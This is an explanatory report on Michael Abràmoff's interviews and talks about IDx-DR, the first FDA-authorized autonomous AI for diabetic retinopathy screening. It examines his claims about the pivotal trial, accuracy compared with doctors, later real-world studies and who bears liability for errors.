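# Michael Abràmoff's public interviews and talks on the first FDA-authorized autonomous AI

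## What did the FDA authorize, and how did Abràmoff explain it to the public?

Michael Abràmoff is an ophthalmologist and computer scientist at the University of Iowa. In 2010 he founded IDx, which develops software to diagnose disease from medical images. On 11 April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the sale of the company's IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, for diabetic retinopathy. It was the first device the agency had allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the images.

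Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by high blood sugar. It usually causes no symptoms at first, when treatment works best. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 24,000 Americans lose vision to it each year, and that fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams.

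Abràmoff trained as an ophthalmologist in the Netherlands, held a fellowship at a neural networks laboratory in Tokyo and helped start two earlier imaging companies. In its July/August 2018 issue, the trade magazine Retinal Physician asked him how he had combined medicine with computing. He said that science should have a "P index", a measure of how many patients a person's work has helped, and that he expected to help the most patients by building diagnostic devices. He wanted IDx-DR to be simple enough for someone with a high school education to run after four hours of training, and he intended it mainly for places like primary care offices and retail clinics rather than ophthalmology practices.

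Abràmoff's public explanations appear in trade interviews, press profiles, podcasts, lectures and a federal hearing, and they need some checking. FDAnews' *Profile* (2018) places the company's clinical trial in eye clinics, when it took place in primary care offices, and dates the company to 2007. Abràmoff himself gave the authorization date as 18 April in Second Opinion Podcast's *A Second Opinion with Dr. Michael Abramoff*, a conversation from about the start of 2020 with Bill Frist, the former US Senate majority leader. IDx later became Digital Diagnostics and renamed the product LumineticsCore. The company's reposts of old articles use the new name, and its repost of Quartz's *The FDA just opened the door to let AI make medical decisions* even inserts it into a quotation from the FDA's 2018 press release, so the originals are safer sources.

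Abràmoff also has a financial stake in what he describes. In the slides for his 2023 lecture, *The Intersection of Health and Innovation*, he disclosed that he was founder, investor, director and consultant at Digital Diagnostics and held patents and patent applications. IDx paid for the trial the FDA relied on, and Abràmoff was the trial's principal investigator. According to the University of Iowa's release *FDA's first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018), co-author James Folk sat on the IDx board. A fuller copy of that release, ScienceBlog's *AI can deliver specialty-level diagnosis in primary care setting*, adds that IDx was a licensed distributor of the camera used in the study.

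### One exam, step by step

The exam happens during an ordinary diabetes visit. A physician or other provider has to order it, because IDx-DR is a prescription device. A staff member then seats the patient at a robotic camera, the Topcon NW400. In *AI Tool Detects Diabetes-Related Eye Condition Without Human Interpretation* (Nicolaus, 2019), Abràmoff explained that the patient looks at a green spot, there is a flash, and the camera takes the picture. The exam requires two pictures of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.

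One of IDx-DR's two algorithms checks the four pictures for focus, color, exposure and field of view, and prompts the operator to retake any that fall short. In the trial, after three failed attempts, the operator put dilating drops in the participant's eyes and tried up to three more times. About 65% of participants had acceptable pictures on the first attempt, and just under 24% needed the drops.

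Once the pictures pass, the diagnostic algorithm on a remote server returns one of two results. A positive result reads "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional", and a negative one calls for rescreening in 12 months, according to the FDA press release preserved in Drug Discovery and Development's *FDA Permits Marketing of AI-based Device to Detect Certain Diabetes-related Eye Problems* (2018). Abràmoff told Frist that the diagnosis takes about 30 seconds and the whole exam five to eight minutes, so the provider can discuss the result before the patient goes home.

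Sometimes the system returns no result even after the patient's pupils are dilated. The FDA's decision summary, available as Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, directs these patients to an eye care provider, because the failure may be a sign of cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy.

The authorization covers adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. It excludes pregnant patients, whose retinopathy can progress very fast, and people with blurred vision, floaters, persistent vision loss or past laser treatment of the eye. IDx-DR does not check for glaucoma or any other disease. The FDA said patients would still need complete eye exams at 40 and 60, and whenever they had symptoms.

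### What the software looks for

Frist asked whether the machine kept learning, or compared each scan with millions of others. Abràmoff answered that when he reads a retina himself, he looks for hemorrhages, exudates (deposits that leak from damaged vessels) and abnormal vessels. IDx built a separate detector for each sign. The developers trained the hemorrhage detector by machine learning, which he explained as repeatedly showing an algorithm patches of retina with and without a hemorrhage and telling it which was which.

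According to the trial paper, the training set held more than a million image patches of lesions. Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image recognition. The detector for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels, the earliest visible sign of the disease) uses an older filter-based method. Another algorithm, trained separately, combines the detectors' outputs into a single disease level. IDx locked the system before the trial began, so it did not learn from the participants. Under a protocol in the FDA's summary, a large enough change to the software requires a new submission to the agency.

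A network can also learn directly from whole photographs labeled "disease" or "no disease" and find its own cues. Abràmoff preferred to fix the cues in advance, and told Frist that his company tries to mimic a clinician's brain as closely as it can. In print, he and his colleagues make the weaker claim that the design is "physiologically plausible" "to some degree". They argue that overlapping detectors make the system less likely to make errors when an image changes slightly, and that signs such as hemorrhages look the same in patients of every race. But IDx-DR raised more false alarms in people under 65, probably because a membrane on the surface of a younger retina reflects light strongly and can be detected as exudates.

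### The pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, the investigators enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for IDx-DR. At the same visit, professional photographers took a second set in stereo, which covered more than twice as much of the retina and included a cross-sectional scan. Readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded this second set without seeing the software's output. Three readers graded each set of photographs, and the majority decided. The trial treated the center's grades as correct and measured IDx-DR against them. Abràmoff told Retinal Physician that he chose the center to meet "the very highest standard for patient safety".

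Of the 900 participants, 892 completed every procedure. Forty of those lacked a usable grade from Wisconsin and another 33 got no result from IDx-DR, which left 819 for the main analysis. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Imageability is the share of patients for whom the system can produce a result.

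| Measure | Raw count | Raw rate | Modeled rate | Target agreed with the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 90.7% | 82.5% |
| Imageability | 819 of 852 | 96.1% | – | – |

Both sets of rates are in circulation. The FDA's press release used the raw ones, and the paper's abstract used the modeled ones.

The gap in specificity comes from how the trial recruited. Partway through, to find enough people with retinopathy, the investigators began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, and 218 of the 621 disease-free participants entered that way. Such patients may be harder to clear than the average person with diabetes, so the statisticians had planned from the start to estimate specificity as if the extra recruitment had not happened. That estimate is 90.7%. This implies that IDx-DR cleared about 91%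 of the disease-free people who enrolled in the ordinary way and about 87% of the others. The much smaller gap in sensitivity comes from the model's standard correction for small samples, which here adds half a person to those the software caught and half a person to those it missed, giving 173.5 out of 199, or 87.2%.

Most of the 25 missed cases were of the less dangerous kind. IDx-DR caught 37 of the 38 participants whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form, but only 16 of the 19 whose cross-sectional scans showed swelling at the center of the retina. Of the 238 people the software flagged, 65 did not have more than mild retinopathy, so roughly one referral in four was a false alarm. The FDA regarded false alarms as a small risk, since these patients were due for a yearly eye exam anyway.

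In an editorial that accompanied the study, Eric Topol of Scripps Research and the ophthalmologist Pearse Keane called it a milestone but also found weaknesses, which Nicolaus reports. The sensitivity of 87.2% beat the 85% target, but its confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Another weakness was that 40 participants had no Wisconsin grade. If the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would drop to 80.7%. The paper notes that this is still above the 75% the trial had set out to rule out, but doesn't mention that it is below 85%. Both critics had ties to other companies in the field, Topol to Verily and Keane to DeepMind, but their arithmetic is correct.

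The 73 participants excluded from the analysis because they lacked a full result also differed from the 819 who were included. Nearly half of the 73 had clouded or ungradable lenses, compared with a tenth of the 819. Black participants made up 47% of those excluded and 28% of those included, which seems inconsistent with the paper's listing of race among the characteristics that did not differ significantly. More than half of the 73 were missing a Wisconsin grade rather than an IDx-DR result, so the imbalance can't be attributed to the software alone.

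### "Autonomous", in the headlines and in his own account

Abràmoff distinguishes assistive AI, which informs a clinician who makes the decision, from autonomous AI, which makes a specific medical decision itself with no clinician reviewing it. According to his lecture slides, the clinician remains liable when the AI is assistive, but the AI's creator is liable when it is autonomous. An IDx-DR exam uses both kinds. An assistive algorithm gives the operator feedback on picture quality, and an autonomous one issues the result.

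Press coverage in 2018 mostly reported that the software worked independently but omitted the word "specific". IFLScience emphasized that independence in its headline, *No doctor needed*. The Register's *US watchdog OKs robo-doc AI that spies eye disease* (2018) described the software as working "all on its own", and Quartz wrote that the FDA was setting a bar for AI "to take over for human doctors". MIT Technology Review, by contrast, wrote that such software probably would not replace doctors anytime soon.

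Before the authorization, Abràmoff told Science News that the system "makes the clinical decision on its own," and a news report carried by MacSurfer repeated the line in April 2018. In the company's announcement, published by the University of Iowa Research Park (2018), he called the authorization "a historic moment" that could transform American health care. Neither statement was false, but he didn't explain in either one how small the system's decision was.

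With Frist, Abràmoff had time to explain that AI in medicine always performs "a narrow task". He called "autonomous" a challenging term and used the comparison of a self-driving car, which drives "without someone holding hands on the wheel". The comparison conveys that nobody supervises the decision as it is made, but it also suggests a broader ability than IDx-DR has. A car has to handle whatever happens on the road, whereas IDx-DR produces one yes-or-no result from four photographs and can return no result if they are poor.

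He then explained that a provider still orders the exam. "There's no physician involved" while the software produces its result, he said, but a physician or other provider has to discuss that result with the patient, because a patient who hears that they might go blind will have questions. When Frist concluded that the machine was equal to or better than a typical specialist, Abràmoff agreed, but only about sensitivity and only "on this very narrow task", and repeated that the test does not replace an eye exam. The FDA's labeling is consistent with this account, since it includes instructions for physicians to review the results and advise patients on referral.

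Topol and Keane objected that a system is not exactly autonomous if a person still has to take the pictures. That objection does not refute Abràmoff's definition, which concerns who makes the decision, not who takes the pictures. His description of the decision is more open to dispute. When Frist asked whether the procedure was screening, he replied, "We call it a screening procedure, but it's early diagnosis." But the FDA requires the label to warn that the device provides "a screening diagnosis only" and that follow-up care is critical. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, likewise describes the software as a way to identify patients who need a specialist, with the final diagnosis still to come.

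## Does he say the machine is safer than doctors, and will it replace them?

Abràmoff says IDx-DR catches diabetic retinopathy more reliably than he does, and that it won't put ophthalmologists out of work. When Frist suggested on A Second Opinion Podcast that a physician must be more accurate than a machine, Abràmoff answered, "I consider myself a pretty experienced retina specialist, and it's better than me." He added that he could not have met the FDA's targets himself.

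### Why he measures against outcomes

His argument starts from how often doctors disagree. He told Frist that two physicians who examine the same patient for retinopathy will differ in about 30% of cases or more. In *Ethical Considerations Recorded Presentation*, an August 2022 lecture to gastroenterologists, he said he also disagrees with himself in about 20% of cases when he sees the same patient two weeks later. He showed pictures of retinal hemorrhages that 80%, 50% and 20% of the ophthalmologists he had surveyed identified correctly.

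When an AI and a doctor disagree, nobody can tell from the disagreement alone which of them is wrong. Abràmoff therefore judges the AI by what happens to the patient. The outcome of an ear infection is clear in a day or so, but retinopathy can take 20 years to run its course, so he relies on a surrogate outcome, a measurable sign that stands in for the later one. Retina researchers have spent 50 years recording which kinds of damage lead to blindness, so a photograph showing a given pattern implies a known risk. Drug trials often use surrogate outcomes, he said, but nobody had tested an AI against one.

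The reasoning is sound, but the pivotal trial follows it less closely than he suggests. The investigators saw each participant at a single visit and did not follow them to see who lost vision. Instead, they used the Wisconsin reading center's grade as a proxy for outcome. The center's readers used a fixed scale, so they should be more consistent than a doctor in a busy clinic, but they were still people judging pictures. In the lecture, Abràmoff ranked a proxy for outcome above "a group of physicians like a reading center", but the proxy in his own trial came from a reading center.

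He made a larger claim in an interview with the American Journal of Managed Care, Delmendo's *Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), where he said IDx-DR was the only diagnostic technique for the disease that a preregistered trial had validated "against clinical outcome". He explained only afterwards that he meant surrogate markers. He also told the American Academy of Ophthalmology that clinicians often disagree while an AI system "gives the same answer every time". That consistency is an advantage, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is correct.

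### 87% against 30–40%

Abràmoff compares results from different studies to show that the software beats ophthalmologists. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87% in the pivotal trial. Earlier studies, which he did not name to Frist, had measured experienced, board-certified ophthalmologists against surrogate outcomes and found a sensitivity of 30–40%. On specificity, he first told Frist that ophthalmologists were "about the same" as the AI, and a little later that "the doctor is still better."

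The concession matters because raising sensitivity tends to lower specificity. A doctor who refers only patients with obvious disease will raise few false alarms but miss many other cases. Part of the gap in sensitivity may therefore come from how readily doctors and the machine refer patients, rather than from a difference in skill.

A comparison across studies can show that a difference is worth investigating, but not how big it is, because the patients, the definition of disease and the method of checking change along with the doctor or software reading the images. The definition alone can change the result substantially. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study of IDx-DR in which three retinal specialists provided the grades for comparison under two sets of criteria. The software's sensitivity was 91% under one set and 68%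 under the other.

Human performance varies just as much with the setting. According to *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, England's national screening program requires its trained graders to catch more than 85% of the disease that needs referral, about the same as the FDA's requirement for IDx-DR. In a London evaluation, the program's graders caught 96.4% of active cases of the most advanced form. They read photographs of dilated eyes under regular quality checks, which is a different task from examining an eye directly in a clinic. The 30–40% figure is therefore a poor guide to what people can do with good photographs and training.

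The review recommends comparing readers on the same patients. One such study ran seven algorithms on photographs from 23,724 US veterans. The algorithms' sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. The researchers withheld the products' names, so the result can't be applied to IDx-DR specifically. Abràmoff's claim that the software is more sensitive than a typical ophthalmologist is plausible, but the pivotal trial did not compare it with ophthalmologists examining the same people.

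### Accuracy outside the trial

Recent European studies suggest that IDx-DR rarely misses serious disease but raises many false alarms. The version tested grades retinopathy as none, mild, moderate or severe. A positive result in the US corresponds to moderate or severe.

In the newest, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Unlike operators in the pivotal trial, they did not dilate pupils or retake pictures that the software had rejected. Staff could not get pictures from 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the pictures of another 26.1%, so more than a third had no result. The researchers compared the results they did get with an ophthalmologist's exam through dilated pupils. IDx-DR overstated the severity in 41.0% of these cases and understated it in 4.8%, or 26 patients.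 For 23 of those 26, an ophthalmologist reading the same photographs also chose too mild a grade, which suggests that some of the damage lay outside the area photographed.

Abràmoff could fairly object that one ophthalmologist's exam is the kind of standard he rejects, but that would not explain the missing results. The software could grade only 32% of patients whose pupils were narrower than 3 mm. Practice helped. The software rejected 46.9% of a medical student's exams on the first day and none on the fourth, but 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

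*Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) compared IDx-DR with a rival, RetCAD, on photographs of the same 758 Polish patients. IDx-DR caught 141 of the 142 patients whose disease needed referral, a sensitivity of 99.3%, but its specificity was only 69%. RetCAD missed 15 of those patients but raised 32 false alarms, compared with 191 for IDx-DR. Which is better depends on whether a health service has a greater need to save specialists' time or to avoid missing disease. The study excluded patients whose photographs IDx-DR had rejected, so it doesn't fairly measure how often the software fails to produce a result.

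*Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) reports IDx-DR's results for 1,141 low-risk patients in Lausanne, none of whom had retinopathy at an earlier exam. IDx-DR cleared 795, and two retinal specialists agreed in every case. It rated 102 patients as moderate or severe, but the specialists found more than mild disease in only four of them. The 98 false alarms among the 1,137 people without such disease give a specificity of about 91%, much the same as in the pivotal trial, but even a fairly specific test produces mostly false alarms when a disease is rare.

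The German and Swiss ophthalmologists both want doctors to stay involved. Riotto and colleagues would trust a negative result but have a specialist check every positive one. This largely happens in the US already, because a positive result leads to a referral. Hunfeld and colleagues want a physician to keep supervising the software. If the physician had to review each result before the patient heard it, the system would no longer be autonomous.

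### What the rates mean for 1,000 people

Suppose that 1,000 people with diabetes take the test, that 10% of them have more than mild retinopathy, and that everyone gets a result. At the pivotal trial's modeled rates of 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, the numbers come out like this:

| | Referred | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| No more than mild retinopathy | 84 | 816 | 900 |
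| Total | 171 | 829 | 1,000 |

About half of the people the test refers have the disease. About one in 64 of those it clears also has it, but is not due for another test for 12 months.

An ophthalmologist with the sensitivity Abràmoff quotes would find 30 to 40 of the 100 cases. But he also told Frist that only about 15% of Medicare patients with diabetes get their yearly eye exam. If patients with diabetic eye disease are no more likely to go than those without it, a specialist who never missed a case would still find only about 15. The low exam rate is a better argument for IDx-DR than the disputed comparison with doctors, because the software can help patients who skip the exam without being more accurate than a specialist.

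Finding the disease helps only if patients then get treatment. For *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Galindez, Wang and colleagues reviewed the records of 225 patients at University Medical Center New Orleans. They judged the software reliable, but 29.8% of the patients who tested positive missed their ophthalmology appointment. At that rate, about 61 of the 87 people in the example would reach a specialist. Abràmoff had cited New Orleans to Frist as a success story, saying that patients there who once waited months could now see an eye care provider the same day.

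### Two warnings to gastroenterologists

In his 2022 lecture, Abràmoff warned that an AI can do well in testing and still make care worse. His example was software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA had cleared it after it proved highly accurate in a comparison with radiologists. In practice, radiologists used it to aid their own reading, and nobody had tested that combination. By his account, Fenton and colleagues tested it in 2007, with data on more than 200,000 women, and found that radiologists did worse with the software than without it. He described this as worse "outcomes" for the women, but the evidence on his slide was about accuracy. Radiologists using the software were less able to tell which women had cancer.

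He concluded that developers should evaluate the whole system in which an AI works, including the camera, the operator's skill and how someone explains the result to the patient. IDx-DR's record supports this conclusion. Much of the trouble in Germany arose before the software had an acceptable picture, while much of it in New Orleans came after the software had given a correct answer. The mammography case also suits his argument for autonomy, since a system that decides alone can't mislead a radiologist, though it can still fail because of a badly trained operator or a missed appointment.

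His other warning drew on the history of gene therapy. Researchers were ready for clinical trials decades ago, he said, but some ran unethical and poorly supervised ones in which young people died. Funding dried up, institutions closed, and the FDA did not approve a gene therapy until 2017, for a disease of the retina. He thought the deaths had set the field back at least ten years and probably twenty, and he expected a similar backlash if careless developers harmed patients with AI. The analogy supports strict testing for everyone, which also benefits a company that has already passed the FDA's tests because it slows down competitors that have not.

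### The "Retinator" and doctors' jobs

Abràmoff often talks about a 2010 editorial on his research in the trade magazine Ophthalmology Times. It was by Peter McDonnell, who directed the eye institute at Johns Hopkins. Abràmoff gives its title as "The Retinator: Revenge of the Machines", after the killer robot in *The Terminator*, and says it expressed ophthalmologists' fear of losing their jobs. He says he won his colleagues over by publishing his results and being open about his work, and now counts McDonnell as a good friend.

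At the end of the editorial, McDonnell asked whether computers would depersonalize medicine or spare physicians "scut work" and leave them more time with patients. He joked that everything would be fine as long as nobody could program a computer to write rambling, unfunny editorials. In a later column, *Do machines think*, he predicted that wise physicians would use machines that detect retinopathy on their own, and spend the time saved on work such as injecting eye drugs.

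Abràmoff makes much the same prediction. He told Frist that ophthalmologists would see more patients who "actually have disease", instead of telling healthy people to come back next year. In *The Retinator*, a podcast from the consulting firm ECG, he said that specialists want to work "at the top of their license", meaning on cases that need their full training. He told the American Medical Association (AMA), in Robeznieks' *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, that talk of AI replacing doctors entirely had been "a phase".

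Yet he told the gastroenterologists that IDx-DR "replaces what a retina specialist like me does". The two statements are compatible if he means that it replaces one exam rather than the specialist's whole job, but whether specialists end up with more work depends on how many patients were coming to them before. Robeznieks reports his estimate that between 15% and 50% of patients who need the exam get it. The example of 1,000 people can be worked through for both ends of that range, and for a place where everyone already goes, supposing that the software takes over all the routine exams and that everyone it refers turns up:

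| Share who had a yearly exam | Specialist visits before | Of these, with disease | Specialist visits after | Of these, with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 15 | 171 | 87 |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 171 | 87 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 171 | 87 |

Within his range, specialists see more people with disease, even if 30% of those referred don't go, as happened in New Orleans. But at the upper end, their total visits fall by about two-thirds. Surgeons and retina specialists might welcome that, though it is less attractive for anyone whose income comes from routine exams, including many optometrists.

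Optometrists were already thinking about this before the FDA authorized IDx-DR. In December 2017, Hampson argued in *The robots have arrived*, a piece for the UK's Association of Optometrists, that the profession had to become "a treatment destination and not simply a step in the pathway". In *AI is not machine learning*, published in Optician magazine, Harvey objected to a plan by Moorfields Eye Hospital and Google DeepMind to sort patients using software that reads cross-sectional scans of the eye. He wrote that deciding who needs a specialist was a key part of an optometrist's job and should take more than one kind of scan. The same objection applies to IDx-DR, which uses only photographs and checks for only one disease.

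Evidence on referrals comes mostly from other products. Atta (2026), in *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, reports on 202 patients screened with EyeArt, a competitor of IDx-DR, at a clinic in Thunder Bay, Ontario. The clinic referred 55 of them to an ophthalmologist, 42 because the software found disease and 13 because it could not complete the exam. The researchers modeled the usual Canadian practice, under which family doctors would have referred all 202, but did not count how many patients would have gone. In England, where most people with diabetes already attend screening, the software could mainly replace work done by the graders who read the photographs. Retinal Physician estimates that the best of eight commercial systems would remove 77% of screening visits from the graders' queue, and the worst 26%.

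Some physicians worried more about human contact than about jobs. An NPR report on the New Orleans clinic, Michigan Public's *As Artificial Intelligence Moves Into Medicine* (2019), describes a nurse practitioner who showed a patient the deposits on her retina, talked to her about her diet and referred her to an ophthalmologist. Abraham Verghese, a physician at Stanford, told NPR that AI could improve care as long as it did not reduce such contact. He wanted help with the messier work of interpreting a patient's clues, and did not think medicine needed "another image recognition" system. The visit went as Abràmoff says it should, with a clinician explaining the result, but the software would not prevent a clinic short of money from cutting that conversation.

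### The 2026 dispute over autonomous AI

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article that went much further than Abràmoff has. It argues that generative AI already matches or outperforms physicians at five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. Its writers include Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI. They contend that once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, a doctor who corrects it will make care worse. Emanuel explained in Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) that the fewer mistakes the AI makes, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is wrong.

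The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, insisted that physicians must stay in the loop. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he said he did not think "simply performing a diagnostic test" counted as practicing medicine. Topol, who had criticized the IDx-DR trial in 2018, objected that the studies behind the article did not come from real-world medicine. Emanuel agreed that few did, which he blamed on the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment.

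Abràmoff shares the article's premise that software working without a doctor's review can do better than a specialist, and his mammography example fits its warning about combining software and doctors. But his claim covers only one yes-or-no question, and his company tested the software on patients in ordinary clinics before selling it. He also leaves the conversation and the treatment to clinicians. Whyte could accept IDx-DR as a diagnostic test without changing his position. Abràmoff would probably find that description inadequate, since he told Frist that the software performs a task "that a doctor normally does" and should carry a doctor's liability for it.

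## Who does he say is responsible when the AI is wrong?

Abràmoff says the company that made the AI is responsible. He says his own company carries medical liability insurance for IDx-DR's decisions, as a doctor does, and that other makers of autonomous AI should accept the same responsibility.

### The FTC hearing

He presented this position in Washington on 13 November 2018, at a hearing on algorithms and AI held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers. His panel included speakers from Adobe and Visa. Miliard, in *FTC hearing*, reports that Abràmoff quoted a former Google engineer who thought that people whose job is to advance technology can't put safety first, and told the FTC that the opposite was true.

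Two accounts of what he said about liability differ. According to *Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*, a 2019 report by the American Medical Association's board, he told the FTC that developers of autonomous AI for patients must assume medical liability. His own account describes a choice by one company rather than a requirement for all developers. In *Coralville startup becomes the first FDA-authorized artificial intelligence diagnostics system*, a 2019 interview with Innovation Iowa, he recalled mentioning that IDx had medical liability insurance because its AI makes some decisions without human oversight.

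He told Innovation Iowa that the remark became "this big thing that went everywhere". He said the AMA wrote a strong letter of support, and the attention helped get him invited to brief the Senate Finance Committee. Until then he had spoken about diabetes and blindness, but afterward people wanted to hear about AI in health care generally, which he called "a much broader discussion".

The AMA's report confirms that the association filed comments with the FTC agreeing that developers of autonomous AI should bear appropriate legal liability. Reporters seem to have taken less notice of Abràmoff's remark. Miliard doesn't mention liability, and neither does Healio's *Physician CEO discusses benefits, challenges to AI in medicine at FTC hearing* (2019), which quotes Abràmoff on data quality, payment and human control.

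### The argument, step by step

Abràmoff explained his reasoning at an online meeting of health systems that belong to the AMA. Robeznieks, in *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, reports it in three steps:

- Doctors are liable for their medical decisions, "and rightfully so".
- A primary care doctor or endocrinologist who uses IDx-DR is in effect outsourcing one decision, the diabetic eye exam, to the AI.
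- The AI's creator, not the doctor, should therefore be liable for how well the AI performs.

The second step is persuasive because most of these doctors aren't trained to read retinal images and couldn't check the result. But they outsource only the reading, and the clinic still chooses which patients to test, takes the photographs and explains the result.

Doctors don't owe compensation every time they are wrong. A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor breached a duty of care, according to *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023), which Abràmoff co-wrote. A breach usually means that the doctor departed from medical custom or acted unreasonably, given the medical knowledge of the time.

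Software can't be reasonable or unreasonable, so it is unclear what being liable "like a doctor" would mean for its maker. The company might have to pay whenever IDx-DR misses disease, or only when it was careless in building or testing the system. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the software wrongly clears 13 while performing as it did in the pivotal trial. All 13 could claim for any resulting harm if an error is enough, but perhaps none could if carelessness is required, since the company tested the system properly and the FDA accepted the error rate.

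The AMA's board reached the same conclusion as Abràmoff for a different reason. It wanted liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI's risks and prevent the harm. This is the better argument because it avoids having to decide who "made" the diagnosis and gives the developer a financial reason to fix faults. It also implies that a clinic should be liable for harm that only the clinic could have prevented.

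### From a company's choice to a definition

Abràmoff's wording became more categorical over time. Around early 2020, he told Frist on A Second Opinion Podcast that "we as a company assume liability", "just like a doctor does". He added, "This AI has medical liability." That can't be literally true, because a patient can't sue software.

By August 2022, Abràmoff had made creator liability part of how he described autonomous AI, telling the gastroenterologists that liability for its decisions was "not anymore with a user". But a company could sell software that works without a doctor's review and have clinics sign a contract accepting liability, and the software would be just as autonomous. His statement makes more sense as a rule he thinks should apply than as a fact about the technology.

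He also told the American Medical Association's (AMA) member health systems that his position on liability was now AMA policy. The text the AMA's board put to its 2019 annual meeting largely supports his claim. Under it, developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment "must accept" liability "arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis", with measures such as insurance and suitable terms in their contracts with users. In 2023, a group of retina specialists described this as the AMA's recommendation in *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use in screening*.

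The board listed misdiagnosis separately from system failure, which suggests that a misdiagnosis could create liability even if nothing malfunctioned. That is a stronger commitment than a doctor makes. But the word "directly" excludes harm that comes from how a clinic uses the system.

The policy is also not law, but a commitment by the AMA to advocate for a rule that would benefit its own members. In a 2016 survey, physicians ranked liability first among the issues to resolve before they adopted digital tools, ahead of privacy, workflow and payment. The board did not reach its view independently of Abràmoff either, since its report describes IDx-DR at length and summarizes his testimony to the FTC.

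### What the promise leaves out

A patient can be harmed even if the software doesn't misdiagnose them. Poor photographs are the most common cause of problems. If IDx-DR accepts a bad picture and then misses disease, the company can hardly blame the operator, because the software is supposed to check the pictures. If it rejects the picture, it has made no decision that the company could be responsible for, and the referral is up to the clinic.

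A clinic might also test someone the FDA excluded, such as a pregnant patient. The company could fairly reply that it never offered the test for her. Saenz and colleagues suggest that a developer may be in breach of contract if its system doesn't meet agreed specifications, such as those the FDA cleared, but a clinic that ignores those specifications would have trouble relying on them. The company's defense would be weaker if it hadn't made the limits clear. The retina specialists say a manufacturer is in error if it doesn't fully disclose an AI's limitations.

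Sometimes the AI's result is correct but nobody acts on it, as with the New Orleans patients who missed their ophthalmology appointments. If one of them went blind, the company would not be liable under either Abràmoff's argument or the AMA's wording, because the software would have been right. The clinic might be at fault if it had failed to explain the result or arrange the referral.

At the FTC hearing, Abràmoff described medical AI as part of a larger health care "system" rather than a product, according to Healio. He wants developers to test the whole system, but his company accepts liability for only one part of it, which is a little inconsistent. The limit is defensible because the company doesn't run the clinic, but it means that "the creator is liable" covers less than a patient might assume.

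Finally, the promise is worth only what the company and its insurer can pay. IDx raised $32.6 million in September 2018, but Abràmoff did not tell Frist how much the company's insurance would cover. Saenz and colleagues note that developers may negotiate a cap on their total liability to a hospital, or have the hospital cover their costs when its own staff are at fault. A company with such a cap could still say that it accepts liability, even though the hospital would bear any loss above the cap.

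Some proposals aim to make compensation more certain. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would set insurance requirements by law, partly to reassure investors. *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology* suggests a shared fund. Approved AI companies would pay into it, and injured patients would receive set amounts according to the harm. The fund could still pay patients after one company had failed. It could also help the 13 people in the example, who might be unable to prove that anyone was careless.

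### What the law requires

Insurance and contracts determine how the company, the clinic and their insurers divide the cost, but they don't stop a patient from suing the doctor. The retina specialists found no universal rule on liability for AI. They divided it in the usual way, with a physician liable for negligence, a health care organization for its staff's errors, and a manufacturer for a defective product.

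The 2023 paper draws on legal scholars who worked through eight situations a physician might face. These come from three yes-or-no questions: whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is correct, and whether the physician follows it. The scholars expected that the physician might be liable in only two of the eight:

- The AI correctly recommends standard care, the physician disregards it, and the patient is harmed.
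- The AI wrongly recommends something other than standard care, the physician follows it, and the patient is harmed.

In experiments, mock jurors often excused physicians who had followed an AI's bad advice. Saenz and colleagues conclude that the main danger for physicians is ignoring a correct recommendation, so trusting a rigorously validated system should reduce their risk.

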